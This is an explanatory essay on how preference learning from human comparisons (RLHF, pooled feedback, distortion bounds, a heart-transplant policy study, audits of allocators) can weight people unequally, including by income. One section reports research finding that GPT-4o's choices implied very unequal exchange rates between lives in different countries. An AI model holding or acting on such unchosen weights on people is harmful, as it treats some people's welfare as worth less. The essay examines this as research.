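If X and Y have equal scores, the chance that a person chooses X is 50%. If X scores 1 higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 3 higher, the chance is 95%. Training runs this in reverse, so if people choose X 73% of the time, X gets a score 1 higher than Y. The formula doesn't include income, so Ana's ability to pay for an answer doesn't raise its score.

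The scores' unit comes from how consistently people choose, so the scores don't measure wellbeing either. Researchers often write the gap in scores as β × (u(X) − u(Y)), where u is a person's utility and β measures how closely their choices follow it. Suppose X is better than Y by 0.1 for Ana and by 0.2 for Ben. If β is 10 for both, Ana chooses X 73% of the time and Ben 88%, and the learner correctly infers that he has twice as much at stake. If Ben rates answers in a hurry between shifts and his β is only 5, he also chooses X 73% of the time, and the learner infers that they have the same amount at stake.

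*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that raters can differ in attention and consistency as well as in their values. If poorer raters tend to have less time for each comparison, their preferences will look weaker than they are. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that choices stop revealing how strong a preference is once they are fully predictable. Someone who always picks X could prefer it slightly or strongly.

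### What pooling does to a strong minority preference

Developers usually fit one set of scores to everybody's choices. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the standard method drops the record of who made each choice. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the result the utility function of a "mythical" user and ask how well a system that serves this user serves real users.

Suppose people ask a chatbot what to do about an unexpected tax bill. One answer recommends an accountant, and the other explains how to apply for a free payment plan. Of the raters, 70% slightly prefer the accountant answer, by 0.1 in utility, and 30% strongly prefer the payment plan answer, by 0.8. If each rater gets no utility from the answer they like less, the average utility is 0.07 for the accountant answer and 0.24 for the payment plan answer.

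| | Raters like Ana choose the accountant | Raters like Ben choose the accountant | All raters together |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 52% | 31% | 46% |
| β = 10 | 73% | under 0.1% | 51% |

The payment plan, which is the better result, wins when choices are noisy (β = 1), but the accountant wins when choices are more consistent (β = 10). Ben has eight times as much at stake as Ana, and at β = 1 his preference moves the probability away from 50% by nearly eight times as much as hers does. At β = 10, it moves the probability only about twice as far as hers, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so the 70% majority outweighs him.

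Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss by its distortion, the best possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. In the example it is 0.24 ÷ 0.07, or about 3.4. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

for some population. This is about 1.08 when β = 1, 2.5 when β = 5 and 5 when β = 10.

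Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this limit. It would still recommend the accountant here, because that answer wins 51% of the time. When β is large, the worst case for ordinary pooled feedback is at least about twice as bad. Gölz and colleagues also found that the distortion from ordinary pooled feedback could grow exponentially with β when developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they normally do.

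In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace that exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to give. When the two match, a version of ordinary feedback that caps extreme scores has distortion that grows only in proportion to β. They conclude in their plain-language summary that diverse preferences alone don't usually break the method. That is reassuring about the average user, but someone in Ben's position can get the wrong answer every time even when the average is close to its best.

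More comparisons of the same kind won't solve the problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that identical comparison data can come from populations whose welfare differs greatly. Developers could collect richer data instead:

- **Repeated choices from known people.** With enough of them, a learner could estimate each person's utilities separately, as Gölz and colleagues note, although it would still need to know each person's β.
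- **Rankings of three or more answers.** *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between pairs can't reveal how preferences are spread across a population, and that longer rankings are necessary.
- **Response times.** *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that timing each choice can recover the average preference of an anonymous group.

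Response times could reintroduce the influence of wealth if they depend on people's circumstances. A quick choice suggests a strong preference, but Ben might be slow because he is using an old phone or reading in his second language.

### Each rater's share of the say

If income isn't in the formula, its influence depends largely on who does the rating. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of an answer, and that the questions in training resemble those the system will face in use. Under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled feedback has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that, for each question, draws one of the raters who labelled it and follows that rater's choice.

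A person's chance of being drawn equals their share of the labels. If Ana rates 30 answers a month and Ben rates 10, she has three times his influence. A company that learned only from subscribers would give no influence to people who can't afford to subscribe.

Use of AI rises with income, at least between countries. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a country with 1% more income per person typically had about 0.7% more use of Claude per person. If the same pattern held between individuals, and people gave feedback in proportion to their use, someone on Ana's income would supply about three times as much feedback as someone on Ben's. Pooled feedback would then weight people by their income to the power 0.7, even though nobody had bid or paid for anything. But individuals may not follow the pattern found between countries, and a company that left business customers' conversations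 out of its training data would exclude some of its heaviest and richest users.

Hired raters can shift the weighting towards poorer people. If a company recruits where wages are low, its raters may be poorer than its users. But raters often judge answers on behalf of other people and follow the company's instructions, so a poor rater's labels don't necessarily favour poor users. For example, a rater who has never hired an accountant might assume that everyone asking about tax can afford one.

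People with little time may also be left out of the results because they answer too few questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the Community Alignment dataset, in which more than 3,000 people in five countries compared chatbot answers. They analyzed only the 2,387 who had given at least 20 responses, because estimating one person's preferences takes a reasonable number of choices.

### Twenty-six people and a transplant policy

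A study of heart transplants shows how much can depend on a small group. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of possible policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, instead of choosing between two patients. Each participant answered about 40 questions. The researchers calculated how much weight each participant gave to six outcomes, scaled each person's weights to add up to 1, and averaged them across participants.

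| Outcome | Average weight |
|---|---|
| More years of life gained per donated heart | 0.37 |
| More patients surviving a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| More patients getting a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| More transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 |
| More transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Shorter journeys for donated hearts | 0.04 |

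The researchers trained an allocation policy to pursue these goals and tested it on American data from 2019. It achieved 95% of the score that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current American rules. The share of patients from disadvantaged communities who received a transplant rose from 58.8% to 66.2%.

These percentages measure success by the values of 26 people from academic communities, 14 of whom had doctorates. The researchers excluded another 22 people who left before finishing. The calculation didn't use anyone's wealth directly, and it counted each participant equally. But if 26 more people had joined and given the disadvantaged communities an average weight of 0.19, the combined weight would have risen from 0.09 to 0.14. A hospital that wants to follow public values would need a much broader sample before relying on the 0.09 weight.

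Scaling each person's weights to add up to 1 is also a choice. It prevents a very consistent participant from counting for more than a hesitant one, but it leaves out how much each person has at stake, as relative utilitarianism does.

Wojtowicz and colleagues make the opposite choice. They estimate each person's preferences from their own comparisons without rescaling them, so someone who answers more consistently gets larger estimates and has more influence on the total. This matters most in their data on kidneys and donated food, where people largely agree about what should count but differ in how strongly they seem to feel about it. Some of that apparent difference in strength could reflect how carefully people answered.

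### Values a model already has

A language model can also weigh people unequally before anyone asks it to allocate anything. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They fitted a utility to each outcome and used these utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India ranked even higher.

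The richest country on the list came last, so this isn't wealth weighting in the usual direction. But the result shows that a model can acquire weights on people that its developers never chose. An exchange rate also avoids one weakness of reward scores, because it compares two lives on the same model's scale and the unit cancels out.

The large ratios need careful interpretation, however. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving N people rises with the logarithm of N. If a is how fast it rises and d is the model's preference for one country over another, the exchange rate is

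e^(d ÷ a).

If d is 0.23 and a is 0.1, the exchange rate is ten to one. But on the Bradley-Terry curve, such a model would choose the favoured country's citizen only 56% of the time when one life was at stake on each side. It would also choose to save ten people over one from the same country only 56% of the time. If a were 1, the same preference between countries would give an exchange rate of 1.26. A high rate can therefore come from a strong bias between countries or from a model that hardly responds to the number of lives.

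A forced choice can't record indifference either. A model with no preference may choose based on the order of the options or the wording, and that habit will appear in the fitted utilities as a value. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that tests of models' cultural values were highly unstable when the format of the questions changed. The exchange rates are a good reason to test a model before letting it allocate anything, but a better test would use the decisions it will actually make.

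Models can learn unequal weights from people's moral choices as well as from their spending. One dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues used comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. The characters included executives and homeless people. A learner trained on those decisions would pick up any tendency to favour executives, even though the decisions involved no money.

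### Choosing the weights openly

Developers who record who gave each label can correct for unequal participation, as a platform can with survey answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a developer who can weight each person's labels separately for each question can reproduce any weighted average of people's preferences. If the labels are anonymous and all count equally, at most one result is possible.

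The developer still has to choose weights, and the right ones depend on the data. Income weights suit the payments in the phone queue, but comparisons between answers aren't measured in money, so they don't need that correction. Giving Ben's labels five times the weight of Ana's would give him extra priority, which is a separate moral judgment. A developer who trained one model on both kinds of data and applied the same income weights to everything would correct for income in Ben's purchases but also give his ratings extra priority.

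Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another approach, which maximises total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor, such as how well they would do if the system picked answers at random. They show that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. On Community Alignment, both pooled feedback and maximising total welfare without a floor left some people worse off than random answers would have. The floor prevented this but reduced average welfare, and most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

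A floor helps anyone the system serves badly, whatever their income. If the chatbot kept sending Ben to accountants, the floor would help him, and it would equally help a millionaire whose unusual tastes the chatbot served badly.

Systems that can give different people different answers can avoid this problem more easily. In the tax example, recommending the accountant to Ana and the payment plan to Ben gives an average utility of 0.31, which is higher than recommending either option to everyone. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that learns from one comparison per person and gives a separate guarantee to every group the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

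If a developer names people on low incomes as a group, the guarantee covers them. But the system needs information on who belongs to the group, both in training and in use. To reach the same accuracy, the developer also needs about ten times as many comparisons in total for a group that makes up 5% of users as for one that makes up half. Personalising answers also can't resolve conflicts over something scarce, such as a place in the phone queue.

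### Working out the weights from the decisions

Outsiders often can't see a system's training data or objective, but they may still be able to infer the weights it gives different people from its decisions, using a method that Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight developed for government programmes. A policy may put one person ahead of another because that person would benefit more or because the policy gives their benefit more weight. The researchers use machine learning to estimate how much each person benefits, then look for the weights that would explain the policy's priorities.

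Suppose an auditor finds that an allocator treats two applicants as equally deserving, although the first, like Ana, would gain 0.005 in utility and the second, like Ben, would gain 0.025. The allocator is acting as if the first applicant's gains count five times as much as the second's. An allocator that sells to the highest bidder would produce this result when η = 1, because both applicants would offer about £500.

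Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight applied their method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave money to poor families. The programme gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also benefited more from it, by enough that the priorities implied a lower weight on their welfare than on that of other households. Someone who looked only at who got priority would have inferred a higher weight.

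An auditor could test a value learner by submitting pairs of invented users who differ in income and in how much they need something, and recording whom the system favours. The result would depend on how the auditor measured the benefits. If the auditor measured them by willingness to pay, the allocator that sells to the highest bidder would seem to give Ana and Ben equal weight.
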